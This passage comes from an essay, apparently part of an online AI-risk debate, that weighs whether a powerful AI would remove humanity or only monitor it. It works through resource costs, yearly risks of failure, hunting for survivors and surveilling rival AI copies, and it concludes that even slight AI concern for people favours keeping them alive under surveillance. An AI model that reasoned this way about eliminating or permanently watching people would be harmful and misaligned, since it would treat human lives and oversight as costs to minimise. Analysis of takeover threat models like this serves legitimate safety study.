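| Far stronger and slightly concerned for people | One billionth | One millionth | Monitoring |

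For the two weaker AIs, monitoring takes 4% of their resources, as in the calculation about police, and has a 0.5% chance of failing each year. Removing people takes 2% of their resources. The AI that depends on people has a 30% chance of losing its position if it tries to remove them, and would lose half of everything it values if they were gone. The independent AI has a 10% chance of losing its position and would lose only 0.1% of what it values.

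The two stronger AIs can monitor people using a trillionth of their resources, with a total risk of about a billionth, as Christiano suggested. Removing people takes one ten-billionth in effort and risk. An AI that places no value on people would choose removal, although the difference is tiny. An AI that gives people a millionth of the weight it gives to everything else would lose a thousand times more by removing them than by monitoring them. The formula leaves out the resources needed to keep the Earth habitable, which Greenblatt put at probably well under a billionth. Including them would not change the last row.

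So Soares is right about an AI that is truly indifferent to people and can remove them at almost no risk. He says that his post is about indifferent AIs, and that he argues elsewhere for expecting AIs to be indifferent. The conclusion that people must be removed therefore depends mostly on the AI's indifference, and little on the impossibility of making people forget how to build AI. An AI that cared slightly about people could let them live and keep that knowledge.

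The result also depends on how the risk of monitoring changes with time. If the yearly chance of failure stayed at 0.01%, the chance of at least one failure in 10,000 years would be 63%. An AI that gave the distant future almost as much weight as the present would find this intolerable. But the AI would presumably become stronger and learn more about how people try to evade it, which would lower the risk. If the risk started at 1% and halved every year, the total chance of failure would never exceed 2%, however long the monitoring lasted.

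Removing people would permanently prevent them from rebuilding AI, but only if nobody survived. If 1,000 capable people survived and the AI stopped watching, they could teach others from the surviving books. A few thousand survivors would have no chip industry and might need centuries to recreate one. That would give the AI a long time, but it would still have to check on the survivors or search the whole Earth to be certain that there were none, and either would require surveillance. The AI might also need to watch its own copies and the other AI systems it had built, since any of them could become a rival. If it already had machines watching large computers for that reason, watching the ones that belonged to people as well would take little extra effort.

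Removing people is irreversible, so an AI that is unsure whether they will be useful, or whether anyone else will one day object to their absence, has a reason to begin by monitoring them instead. The arrangement would be precarious for the people, who would stay alive only as long as the AI found it worthwhile.
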